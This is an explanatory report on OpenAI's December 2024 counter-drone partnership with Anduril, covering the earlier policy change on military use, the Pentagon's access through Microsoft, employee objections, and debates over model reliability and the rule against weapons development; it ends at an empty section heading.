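# OpenAI's December 2024 partnership with Anduril on counter-drone defense

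## How OpenAI moved from a military ban to defense work, 2023 to November 2024

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anduril Industries, an American weapons maker, announced that they would apply OpenAI's models to systems that detect and stop hostile drones. It was OpenAI's first announced partnership with a defense contractor. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI's published rules still barred military use of its models. Some OpenAI employees objected to the new work.

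OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and became a more conventional for-profit business only in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Its best-known products use large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to process and produce language. OpenAI's charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and defines the term as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, the company also promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The charter does not mention armies or weapons. OpenAI set the limits for its customers in a separate document, the usage policies, which list prohibited uses of its models.

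Anduril has worked for the military and the border authorities from the beginning. Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset, founded it in 2017 with four partners and recruited many of its first employees from Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense and intelligence contracts. Anduril makes drones, cruise missiles and sensor towers. Its Anvil is a small quadcopter that rams other drones in the air. Its central product is Lattice, software that merges data from many sensors into one picture and lets an operator direct drones and weapons. In August 2024 investors valued the company at $14 billion.

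A counter-drone system, which the military calls a counter-unmanned aircraft system (CUAS), detects, tracks, identifies and stops hostile drones. Radars, cameras and radio receivers pick up an object. Software combines their readings into a track and helps the operator judge whether the object is a hostile drone, a friendly aircraft or a bird. If the operator approves, the system jams the drone's radio link or navigation, or brings it down with an interceptor, a gun or a missile. Small drones fly low and are hard to see on radar, so all of this may have to happen within a minute or two. By 2024 militaries had good reason to want better systems. Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other with large numbers of cheap drones, and US warships in the Red Sea were shooting down Houthi drones with missiles that cost far more than the drones. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers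 at Tower 22, a base in Jordan.

### The ban and its removal

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), dated February of that year, applied to "all users of OpenAI’s models, tools, and services". The company warned that it might suspend the accounts of serious offenders. It prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare", and separately prohibited "high risk government decision-making".

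Even then, it was unclear how firmly OpenAI meant to hold to this ban. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the military and the spy agencies, told a conference that the agency expected tools like ChatGPT to help it predict things a human analyst might miss. OpenAI's policies appear to have plainly forbidden this use. But when a reporter asked OpenAI about it, a spokesperson sent a link to the policies and declined to comment further, according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023).

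On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the page and removed the phrase "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), which broke the story two days later, reported that the new text had a general instruction not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the outlet that the rules still barred everyone, including the military, from using the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others, destroy property or break into computer systems. The new wording on weapons was, if anything, broader than the old, since it named use as well as development. But OpenAI had dropped its blanket exclusion of military customers, so a military could now use the models for purposes the remaining rules allowed.

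Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that moving from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support a military's operational infrastructure, as long as nobody counted that infrastructure as a weapon. She thought the distinction disingenuous, because a weapon works only as part of a larger system that includes command and control. Her point applies to Anduril, whose Lattice software is used for command and control. Heidy Khlaaf, a machine-learning safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on the risks of military use, objected that the old text had ruled out military work, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law, and that much of warfare is lawful. She also expected the models' bias and factual errors to make military operations less precise and more harmful to civilians.

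OpenAI's account of its reasons grew over several days. The company first said the rewrite was meant to make the page clearer and more readable, and the changelog entry for that date in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still gives only that reason. Felix then added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In a statement to The Washington Times (2024), the company wrote that it "was not clear" whether the old rules would have allowed such projects. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, went furthest in an interview at Davos on 16 January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that she described the old rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" that people read as excluding work they approved of. Her examples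 were the DARPA project to secure open-source software and early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

This explanation is believable but doesn't fully account for the change. OpenAI was already working with DARPA, and the old wording did put that work in doubt. But an exception for cybersecurity and veterans' health would have removed that doubt just as well, and OpenAI removed the whole term instead. Felix had also written that the company wanted "the ability to have these discussions", which suggests it wanted to leave open uses it had not yet decided on.

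The change surprised some OpenAI staff. Many reportedly learned of it from the press, and executives later addressed it at a company-wide meeting, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure*, which retells a March 2026 WIRED investigation.

### Pentagon access through Microsoft

The same investigation suggested that the ban may never have kept OpenAI's models away from the Pentagon. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, WIRED cited unnamed sources in reporting that the Defense Department had experimented with the models through Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had broad rights to sell OpenAI's technology and did so through its own Azure OpenAI Service.

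Microsoft opened that service to US government customers in June 2023. According to Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government*, an agency kept its applications and data in Azure Government, a separate cloud with stricter security, and sent its queries over Microsoft's encrypted network to the OpenAI models, which ran in the ordinary commercial cloud. Microsoft approved the customers and decided whether an agency could change the content filters or switch off the logging of its queries. The document describes no role for OpenAI, and it is hard to see how the company could have spotted a breach of its rules by an agency that bought access this way.

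Part of WIRED's account had been public for almost three years. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that in June 2023 an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon office that collects and shares military research, confirmed that it would experiment with the models through the new service. The Pentagon's intention is therefore well documented, but the evidence that the tests took place comes from WIRED's sources, and neither report establishes how large they were. The tests could not have included top-secret work, because Microsoft only announced clearance for every level of classified data in April 2025, in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

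Microsoft's position is that OpenAI's ban did not apply. A spokesperson told WIRED that the Azure service fell under Microsoft's own terms. The company had taken the same position two years earlier in The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), saying that if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool under a Microsoft contract, Microsoft's policies governed the use. That may well be right as a matter of contract, but it is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 policies, which OpenAI had addressed to every user of its models, with no exception for people who got them from Microsoft. OpenAI's employees were apparently also confused at the time about whether the ban applied, according to WIRED's report as relayed by The Hans India, and they noticed Pentagon officials visiting the San Francisco offices.

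The April 2024 article was about a Microsoft presentation from October 2023, when the ban was still in force. At a training seminar that the US Space Force hosted for the Defense Department, Microsoft suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make artificial images for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a fight and direct troops and fire. Microsoft told The Intercept that this was only a potential use and that no such work had begun. Liz Bourgeous, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that OpenAI had played no part in the pitch, had sold no tools to the Defense Department and had seen no evidence of its models being used this way. OpenAI did, however, give its own presentation at the seminar, which was about what AI companies could offer the Pentagon.

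### Courting defense customers in 2024

After lifting the ban, OpenAI gradually moved closer to the national security establishment. In June 2024, Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined its board (The Washington Times, 2025). *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described several other steps. OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies quickly, in the hope of winning Defense Department work. In August, Microsoft and Palantir agreed to provide AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings. In October, OpenAI hired Palantir's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, for the same role. Lazzaro conceded that the hire alone might mean nothing, and the sales arrangements are clearer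 evidence of OpenAI's move toward defense work.

OpenAI reportedly turned down a place in FedStart, a Palantir program that lets other companies run their software inside Palantir's government-approved systems, because it judged the program too risky.

The fullest public account of what OpenAI was willing to do came on 24 October 2024, the day the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI. OpenAI (2024) welcomed the memorandum and set out four values that would guide its own work in the field:

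- **Democratic values:** AI should promote freedom, protect individual rights and foster innovation.
- **Safety:** the aim is to protect people from harm, and to use AI to reduce risks and safeguard human rights.
- **Responsibility:** AI should serve the common good and must not cause harm or infringe basic rights.
- **Accountability:** government and national security uses should have oversight, clear guidelines and ethical standards.

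Two internal teams, Product Policy and National Security, would check each proposed use against these values and against the usage policies, which still prohibited harming people, destroying property and developing weapons. OpenAI did not say what would happen if the values conflicted. It also did not promise to publish the results of its reviews, so outsiders could not tell how strict the process was.

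OpenAI gave three examples of work it was already doing: helping DARPA with the defense of computer networks, cutting paperwork at the US Agency for International Development, and doing bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. For the future, it suggested scientific research, logistics, translation and summarization, and studying and reducing civilian harm. Most of this is office or laboratory work. None of the examples involved air defense or a model helping someone decide, in real time, whether to shoot at something. OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership less than six weeks later.

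OpenAI offered the list only as examples, and elsewhere in the statement it wrote that AI could "help protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict", which is broad enough to include shooting down drones. It would therefore be too strong to call the Anduril partnership a contradiction. Still, a reader in October would have had little reason to expect OpenAI's next partner to be a weapons maker. Neither company has published a timeline, but a deal of this kind seldom comes together in six weeks. If talks with Anduril were already under way, OpenAI chose examples much milder than what it was negotiating.

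OpenAI's competitors were also moving into defense work. In November 2024 Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees, joined with Palantir to offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* noted. The same month Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors, although its license had until then ruled out military use. In 2018 thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used image recognition to analyze drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* calls that protest the peak of Silicon Valley's opposition to the Pentagon, and attributes the later change in attitude to tension with China, the war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's efforts to win over startups.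 Google later earned hundreds of millions of dollars from defense contracts. By the time OpenAI's employees raised their objections, most of the large American AI developers had already taken defense work.

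## What OpenAI and Anduril said they would build

Anduril issued the joint announcement as a press release, which remains the main public source on the plan. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* reproduces the full text. The companies said they would combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and Lattice, focusing on counter-drone systems and their ability to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in ...".

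The companies said they "will explore" how AI models could quickly synthesize time-sensitive data, reduce the burden on human operators, and improve situational awareness, which means the operator's grasp of what is in the air nearby and what it is doing. This wording committed them to research but not to delivering a product. They also set no targets, such as seconds saved or false alarms avoided, that outsiders could use to measure the results.

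All three aims concern the operator's knowledge and workload. The companies did not write that a model would pick targets, choose weapons or fire, but they didn't rule it out, and "respond" is one of the functions they wanted to improve. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, spoke of helping operators "make faster, more accurate decisions", which fits an advisory role for the model.

The companies wrote that the models "will be trained on" Anduril's library of data about drone threats and counter-drone operations. This most likely meant fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a finished model on a smaller, specialized dataset. Neither company described the contents of the library, though labeled sensor recordings and logs of operators' actions are the obvious candidates. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) that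 OpenAI would use the data to train its software "for these defense systems", which suggests a separate version of a model for Anduril's products. Munene wrote more broadly in *OpenAI Joins Forces with Anduril to Boost US Drone Defense* that OpenAI would use the data to improve its models for national security applications. The announcement doesn't make clear which reading is right, or whether OpenAI could offer the trained model to other customers.

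The companies justified the partnership mainly by competition with China. They called the race to lead in AI a pivotal moment and warned that if the United States "cedes ground", it could lose the technological edge that protects it to adversaries who do not share its commitment to freedom and democracy. That is a reason for AI companies to work with the military in general, but no particular reason to think that OpenAI's models would improve counter-drone systems. The drones that had recently killed or threatened American troops, in Jordan and the Red Sea, were not launched by China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a reason more specific to the project, saying the partnership would help ensure that OpenAI's technology "protects U.S. military personnel".

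In the passage about China, the companies also wrote that they wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to have the most advanced AI available, a goal that goes well beyond drones. Axios called anti-drone systems the partnership's "initial focus." The announcement doesn't use the word "initial," but Axios's reading seems fair.

At the end of the announcement, the companies promised "robust oversight" and "technically-informed protocols emphasizing trust and accountability". They named no overseer and published no protocols. They also did not mention in the announcement the two internal review teams that OpenAI had named in October.

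### Missing terms and stated limits

The companies did not disclose the financial terms, as Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* and NextGen Defense noted, so it isn't clear who was paying whom. They gave no duration or delivery date and named no military customer. They also did not say which model they would use. The announcement mentions GPT-4o and o1 only as examples of what OpenAI makes, although NextGen Defense took the project to involve models of that kind.

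The companies also did not specify where the models would run. In December 2024, customers reached OpenAI's leading models over a network connection to remote data centers. A base under attack may lose that connection to jamming or damage. Running the models on an edge device, a computer in the field such as one on a sensor tower, would avoid the problem. But an edge device has much less computing power than a data center and would probably need a smaller model.

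Press reports attributed three limits to the project, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The defensive-only limit has the best support. A spokesperson said the partnership fit OpenAI's policies because it focused on systems that defend against unmanned aerial threats, according to NextGen Defense. In its narrowest form, the assurance covers only US personnel and facilities. In the broader announcement, the companies wrote of protecting allied as well as American forces, and they listed "legacy manned platforms", meaning older aircraft with people on board, among the threats. The mention of manned platforms may just be loose drafting, since the stated focus was on unmanned systems, but helping to shoot down a crewed aircraft is more serious than helping to destroy a machine.

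There is less evidence for a second limit, that OpenAI's technology would not be used in Anduril's other weapons. Munene attributed this to both firms without quoting anyone or naming a spokesperson. The claim probably comes from Bloomberg's coverage of the deal, and it does not appear in the joint announcement. It is plausible, because OpenAI's policies still prohibited weapons development and Anduril also makes cruise missiles. But the two uses would be hard to separate in software, because Anduril uses Lattice across its products. A model built into Lattice for counter-drone work would be part of the same program that directs other drones and weapons.

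The third limit became public in 2026, when WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that the partnership covered only unclassified work. Neither company had mentioned classification in the announcement.

### An intercept at Anduril's test site

In late November 2024, shortly before the announcement, Anduril showed a reporter the kind of system the partnership was meant to improve. MIT Technology Review's *We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril’s vision* (2024) describes the demonstration, at a weapons test site in the foothills east of San Clemente, California. In the scenario, a drone threatened a US or allied military base. Two large screens showed the picture Lattice was assembling, and the operator used a mouse.

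| Event | What the software did | What the operator decided |
|---|---|---|
| A truck drives toward the base | A Sentry tower, which carries cameras and other sensors, recognized the truck as a possible threat. Lattice marked it on the screen and offered to send a Ghost surveillance drone | To send the Ghost, with one click |
| The truck goes behind some hills and the tower loses sight of it | The Ghost had flown itself toward the truck using the tower's data, and kept the truck's position on the screen | Nothing |
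| Someone gets out of the truck and launches a drone | Lattice labeled the drone a threat and offered to send an attack drone | To send the attack drone |
| The attack drone approaches | The attack drone flew itself and locked on to the target | Nothing |
| The strike | The attack drone would have flown into the target at speed | One more click would have ordered the strike |

Anduril stopped before the last step because it may not bring down drones at that site.

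The operator made two decisions and would have made a third. The software made the judgments in between, including that the truck and then the drone were threats. An operator can always decline to send an interceptor, but gets that choice only if the software has flagged something. If the tower had misclassified the truck as a harmless delivery, Lattice would not have shown the operator any options for responding.

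The demonstration showed Lattice rather than OpenAI's models. The companies had not yet announced their partnership, and the article doesn't mention a language model at any step. Ordinarily, image-recognition software identifies a truck on camera and an autopilot flies the drone toward it. The demonstration was also easy, since it involved only one truck and one drone, and the host had a strong incentive to make it go smoothly.

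The exercise looks more impressive compared with common military practice. MIT Technology Review described how one soldier might turn a camera by hand to look for drones, then use a messaging app about as advanced as AOL Instant Messenger to report what it shows to a second soldier at the weapon. Much of the delay comes from moving information between people and between machines from different manufacturers. In the exercise, Lattice removed most of that delay without OpenAI's help, which leaves less for a language model to do than the announcement might suggest.

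### The Lattice Mesh contract

The exercise was part of Anduril's pitch for Lattice Mesh, the part of its software that shares data among sensors, vehicles and weapons, including those of other manufacturers. Military units "publish" data from their equipment to the network and "subscribe" to feeds from others. On 3 December 2024, the day before the OpenAI announcement, the Pentagon announced a $100 million agreement with Anduril to expand Lattice Mesh, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril wins $100M deal from CDAO to scale ‘edge data mesh’ capabilities*. Any US military service or combatant command can use the agreement. DefenseScoop called it a three-year deal but gave an estimated completion date of November 2028, almost four years after the award.

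The agreement came out of a prototype that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had been running for three years and had tested in exercises where American and coalition units exchanged data, according to the office's announcement, *DoD Chief Digital and AI Office Announces Award of Edge Data Integration* (2024). The government would own the data infrastructure, and other companies could connect their own data and applications to it. The announcement does not mention Anduril or the amount of the award.

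Defense One suggested that the OpenAI deal "may be connected" to this contract. Anduril's statements give this some support. In its press release, published by ASDNews as *CDAO Awards Anduril Production Agreement to Deliver Edge Data Mesh* (2024), Anduril credited the mesh with delivering data for "mission-relevant generative artificial intelligence (AI) solutions". It also said that it could add connections for systems that counter autonomous machines, DefenseScoop reported. But the Pentagon mentioned neither OpenAI nor generative AI in its announcement, and the competition for the prototype began long before the partnership. The mesh would have been a natural source of data for OpenAI's models, but there is no public evidence that any of the $100 million paid for them.

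According to Defense One, an Anduril spokesperson said that OpenAI's language model could help turn the mass of battlefield data into something operators and analysts can use, and that OpenAI's tools would help "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately". WIRED attributed the same sentence about drone threats to a former OpenAI employee. Defense One's attribution seems more likely because the sentence reads like a prepared company line, but the conflict remains unresolved. The sentence adds little to the announcement, so its source would matter mainly to someone who wanted to use it as independent confirmation from inside OpenAI.

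On 6 December, Anduril and Palantir announced that they would compile data from Lattice, including highly sensitive classified information, to train AI models. Anduril said that "exabytes of defense data" were "currently evaporating". MIT Technology Review expected the larger collection to greatly help Anduril's work with OpenAI. But if WIRED's later report about unclassified work is correct, the classified data should have been off limits to the partnership.

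### Where a language model could fit

Neither company has published a design, so most of the possible uses are inferred from what language models do well and badly. But WIRED reported that Anduril had already tested open-source language models for one of them, the command interface. The operator gives an order in ordinary language, and the model translates it into instructions that the machines can carry out.

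*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) describes a design of this type for drones in general. The language model interprets the person's order, and separate components plan the route, work out the detailed path and control the aircraft. Human pilots can inspect and change the input to each component. The researchers hope language models will eventually take a central part in planning and control but consider current models too limited for that.

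Anduril already had a simpler voice interface working by September 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a demonstration in Texas in which an engineer directed four drones by speaking a few of the standard code words that military pilots use on the radio. The software requested authorization before sending a drone to intercept a simulated aircraft, and again before engaging it. This depended on preparation in Lattice, where planners could set the patrol area, choose the formations and specify when the drones had to ask for permission. The magazine mentions speech-to-text software but no language model, and a fixed list of code words doesn't need one. A language model would be useful when an operator departs from the list and says, for example, "send something to look behind that ridge". Misunderstandings are also more likely then, so a sensible design would display the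 interpreted command and wait for the operator to confirm it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) later reported that OpenAI's technology had this role of translating commands in a Pentagon drone-swarm trial.

Summaries are closer to the announcement's wording about synthesizing data. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists synthesizing real-time intelligence and recommending courses of action among the command tasks for which governments are considering language models. At a base, a model could condense forty alerts into three sentences, or search the logs to check whether a similar drone had appeared that week. There is a need for this. Zak Kallenborn, a warfare analyst, told MIT Technology Review that drones, cameras and other sensors now collect more information than a person can simply sit down and deal with.

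A summary leaves things out, though, and on a busy night the operator may see little besides the summary. Anduril told MIT Technology Review that the Mesh does not make recommendations and only surfaces time-sensitive information. Adding a language model would make that distinction harder to maintain, because describing an object as "probably a bird" is close to recommending that the operator ignore it.

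Language models are a poor fit for radar tracking. A tracker predicts where an object should be at the next radar reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and corrects its estimate of position and speed. It repeats this for every object, often many times a second. Long-established mathematical methods do this on small computers with predictable timing. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, takes a variable amount of time, and sometimes gives a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty. The same objections apply to steering an interceptor in its last seconds of flight.

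An example with invented numbers shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that radar detects a drone 3 km away, flying straight at the base at 100 km/h, or about 28 meters per second, so that it will arrive in about 108 seconds. If a language model takes 5 seconds to reply, the drone covers about 140 meters, less than 5% of its approach. The operator has time for one or two such delays, but ten questions in a row would take up almost half of the available time. If hills hid the drone until it was 500 meters away, the operator would have only 18 seconds, and a single reply would take more than a quarter of that. The delay would be too long for steering an interceptor that adjusts its course 20 times a second, because it would miss 100 adjustments during one reply.

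False alarms are probably a better target. In a second invented example, a counter-drone system tracks 1,000 objects a day, one of which is a hostile drone, and classifies 99% of both hostile and harmless objects correctly. It would wrongly flag 1% of the 999 harmless objects, producing about ten false alarms for each real one, so only about 9% of alarms would be real. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless object in a thousand, about half its alarms would be false.

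A language model could act as a second check on these alarms by comparing each one with flight plans, earlier tracks and notes from the previous shift. Suppose it dismissed eight of the ten false alarms, but also one in every hundred real ones. The operator would have far fewer alarms to check, but the share of hostile drones brought to the operator's attention would fall from 99% to about 98%. With one attack a day, the number missed in a year would rise from about four to about seven.

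## The dispute inside and outside OpenAI, December 2024

Some OpenAI employees objected on the company's internal forums on Wednesday 4 December, the day of the announcement. The Washington Post reviewed their messages, but this account relies on a second-hand version of its report, The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. That article paraphrases the employees and includes neither their names nor how many objected.

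Employees doubted that OpenAI could confine its technology to drone defense, and asked how the company would prevent its use against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. One employee accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Staff also called for more transparency. The public announcement gave few details, and employees outside the project may have known little more. Some staff supported the partnership, but The Decoder doesn't report their reasons.

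WIRED reported in March 2026 that a few dozen people had joined the discussion in a Slack channel. They were a small share of OpenAI's staff, which numbered well over a thousand in December 2024, and their views may not have been typical. People who post about a deal on the day it becomes public tend to have strong views about it, and colleagues who stayed silent may have approved, not cared, or disliked the deal. The protest was much smaller than the one at Google in 2018. It was also less formal than one at Google's DeepMind, where, according to Axios, employees had signed a letter against the company's military work in the summer of 2024.

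OpenAI's leaders responded quickly, telling staff that the work with Anduril concerned only defensive systems. They also argued that democratically elected governments need advanced technology, because authoritarian states will pursue military AI whatever OpenAI does. Altman said the company was "proud to help keep safe the people who risk their lives" for the country.

The claim about authoritarian states is probably true, but it only gives the US military a reason to want good AI. It doesn't show that OpenAI had to supply it, since Anthropic and Meta had already offered their models. Their offers also weaken the objection, because the Pentagon could probably have found similar help elsewhere if OpenAI had refused.

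Some employees replied that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. They had a point, since a company that supplies an American weapons maker can't assume that its technology will stay with democracies. In June 2026 the State Department approved the sale of $1.98 billion of Anduril's counter-drone equipment to Kuwait, a monarchy whose emir had dissolved the elected parliament in 2024. *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait* (Binnie, 2026) reported that the package includes Lattice, though nothing public indicates that it includes OpenAI's models. But the sale is an awkward example for the employees. Kuwait made its request after Iranian attacks on its infrastructure, according to C4ISRNET's *US approves Kuwait request to buy nearly 2 billion of counter drone* (2026), and people under an authoritarian government need protection from drones as much as anyone else.

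### The case for the deal

The most direct argument for the partnership was that drones were killing soldiers. Schimpf cited "urgent Air Defense capability gaps across the world" in the joint announcement, as published by ASDNews. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that better information would let operators make better decisions "while staying out of harm's way".

Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discussed the deal in a Washington Post op-ed on 23 December. CSET's *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024) has the same headline, which sums up her view. She also told GZERO Media that there was "a lot of both interest and pressure" on national security agencies to try out generative AI. If agencies are going to experiment, it makes sense to involve the developer's engineers, who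 should know a model's weaknesses better than a reseller does. But the pressure is also a reason for caution, because an agency may adopt a tool before anyone has shown that it works.

Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, made a broader case in testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 5 December, the day after the announcement. He argued that deterrence depends on an industry that can produce "orders of magnitude more weapons and military platforms", and that only new kinds of autonomous systems can be produced in those numbers in time.

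This is an argument for autonomous weapons in general, but it also applies to the OpenAI deal. A military with thousands of drones and interceptors can't give each one its own crew. When Anduril presented a jet-powered interceptor called Roadrunner in 2023, Brose said that using such systems in large numbers would require less manpower and more autonomy, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril develops new Roadrunner drones* (2023). Software that condenses information for the remaining operators would also reduce the number of people needed.

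On a panel in July 2025, transcribed in Aspen Security Forum's *From Acquisition to Adoption* (2025), Brose recalled that Anduril first deployed counter-drone systems in the Middle East five or six years earlier, and had to keep rebuilding and redeploying them as Iranian attack drones and other threats changed. This experience supports the plan to train models on Anduril's data, since few companies have records from years of such deployments. It also means that a model trained on last year's drones could do badly against this year's.

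### Keeping the work to hostile drones

Anduril's products suggest that employees were right to ask about crewed aircraft. Roadrunner-M, the version of the interceptor with an explosive warhead, is poorly suited to small quadcopters. Luckey told reporters in 2023 that an attack drone like the Iranian Shahed was near the low end of the range of targets for Roadrunner-M, and that it could also be used against "full-sized aircraft", DefenseScoop reported. He described Anduril's air defense as a whole in similar terms in The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover*.

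The War Zone also relayed Bloomberg's description of a Roadrunner test in Nevada. One of Anduril's towers tracked a target drone and passed its speed and course to Lattice. The operator reviewed images of the drone, manually marked it as hostile, launched the interceptor and then ordered it to engage. An operator could follow the same steps against a piloted aircraft. Whether an operator does so depends on their judgment and the military's rules on opening fire, which OpenAI does not control.

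OpenAI could build a limit into the model that lets it identify crewed aircraft but not help anyone attack them. Making the model refuse all requests about crewed aircraft would be a bad idea, because the operator needs to know if a radar contact is an airliner, and a model that stopped answering at that point would make a fatal mistake more likely. Even the narrower limit would be stricter than OpenAI's assurance that the work was defensive, because shooting down a bomber on its way to a base is also defense.

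James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review raised a more general objection, that a company supplying the military does not decide how the military uses its product. Luckey accepts that premise, and Fortune (2026) reported that he and the Pentagon think the government, not a private contractor, should decide which uses are permitted. There is a democratic argument for this, since voters can replace a government but not OpenAI's executives. But it is hard to reconcile with the assurance OpenAI gave its staff, because if Luckey is right, OpenAI promised to keep a limit that only the government should set.

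O'Donnell's objection is a little too strong for software, because OpenAI can log, filter or cut off the use of a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI cited cloud deployment, cleared staff and contract terms as safeguards for its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. It would lose most of that control over a copy on an edge device at a remote base. OpenAI can also give up control by contract. When the Pentagon wanted to offer ChatGPT to its staff, it asked for "all lawful uses", which would have barred OpenAI from imposing its own limits, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. The Anduril contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could enforce the defensive-only limit.

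### Reliability of the models

Critics also doubted that the language models of December 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1, were accurate enough for this work. Defense One noted at the time that some researchers saw accuracy and privacy risks in the military use of language models trained on large amounts of public data. Khlaaf, who had criticized the policy change in January, was a safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, while the company was developing risk assessments for its coding tool Codex, according to AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. In that 2025 interview, she criticized leading AI companies as far too cavalier about using generative AI where the risks are high.

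Anduril answered that the model informs the operator, who makes the decision. That protects people only if operators notice the model's mistakes. In November 2024 CSET, Probasco's center, had published a report on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" to make obvious errors. In an example from air defense, US Patriot missile crews shot down a British jet and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq after their systems misidentified the aircraft, killing three people.

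Two later studies tested language models on military decisions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o tied for first place with an average of 95.4% and almost never refused to answer. But the test was fairly easy, since each question had three options and the right answer came directly from a passage of military doctrine. Models did worse when they had to weigh competing values. Johns and colleagues consider it premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls. They also acknowledge that their test leaves out uncertain sensor data and deliberate deception, both of which matter a great deal in counter-drone work.

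*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945 and compared their recommendations with international humanitarian law. The recommendations of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro complied with the law in 88.5% of the cases where a legal limit applied, and the model refused to answer about 18% of the scenarios. Three models small enough to run on an edge device complied in 31% to 38.5% of cases. Heavy compression reduced the small models' compliance to between 7.5% and 14.5%. Each decision still took 17 to 20 seconds on a gaming laptop, enough time for a drone flying at 100 km/h to cover about half a kilometer.

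The exact percentages may be unreliable because language models did the scoring, using checklists from experts in military law, and all three scoring models were also among the nine under test. More importantly, neither study covered the work that OpenAI and Anduril described. Recommending a course of action in a civil war is much harder than condensing a list of alerts, and a short summary takes less time to generate than a battle plan. The small models also had no special training on counter-drone data.

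These results are good evidence against letting such models choose targets, especially on small computers in the field, but weak evidence against using them to summarize. Settling the question of summaries would require a trial comparing operators' mistakes with and without the model, and neither company has published one.

### The rule against developing weapons

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the partnership was consistent with the company's policies, which still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. Khlaaf answered that defensive weapons are still weapons. She is clearly right in the ordinary sense of the word. Roadrunner-M carries a high-explosive warhead, and so does one version of the Anvil quadcopter, as Binnie noted.

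In the Nevada test, the interceptor sent images and sensor data back to Lattice during the flight, and the operator used Lattice to order the attack. Because Lattice is part of how the weapon finds and hits its target, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that improving an operator's screen is different from developing the interceptor. Suchman had warned in January that the new policy left room for this kind of work.

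A better defense of OpenAI's position starts from the purpose of the rule. The January 2024 text gave developing weapons as an example of harming people, and a system that destroys unmanned drones protects people. But the text also prohibited using the models to destroy property, and a hostile drone is property, so taken literally, the rules would forbid helping anyone shoot one down. OpenAI is unlikely to have meant that, so it must have been reading an unwritten exception for defense into its rules. The company was free to interpret its own policies this way, but employees and customers who read the published text could not have known that the exception existed or how far it went, which lends some support to the call for transparency.

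### The mission to benefit all of humanity

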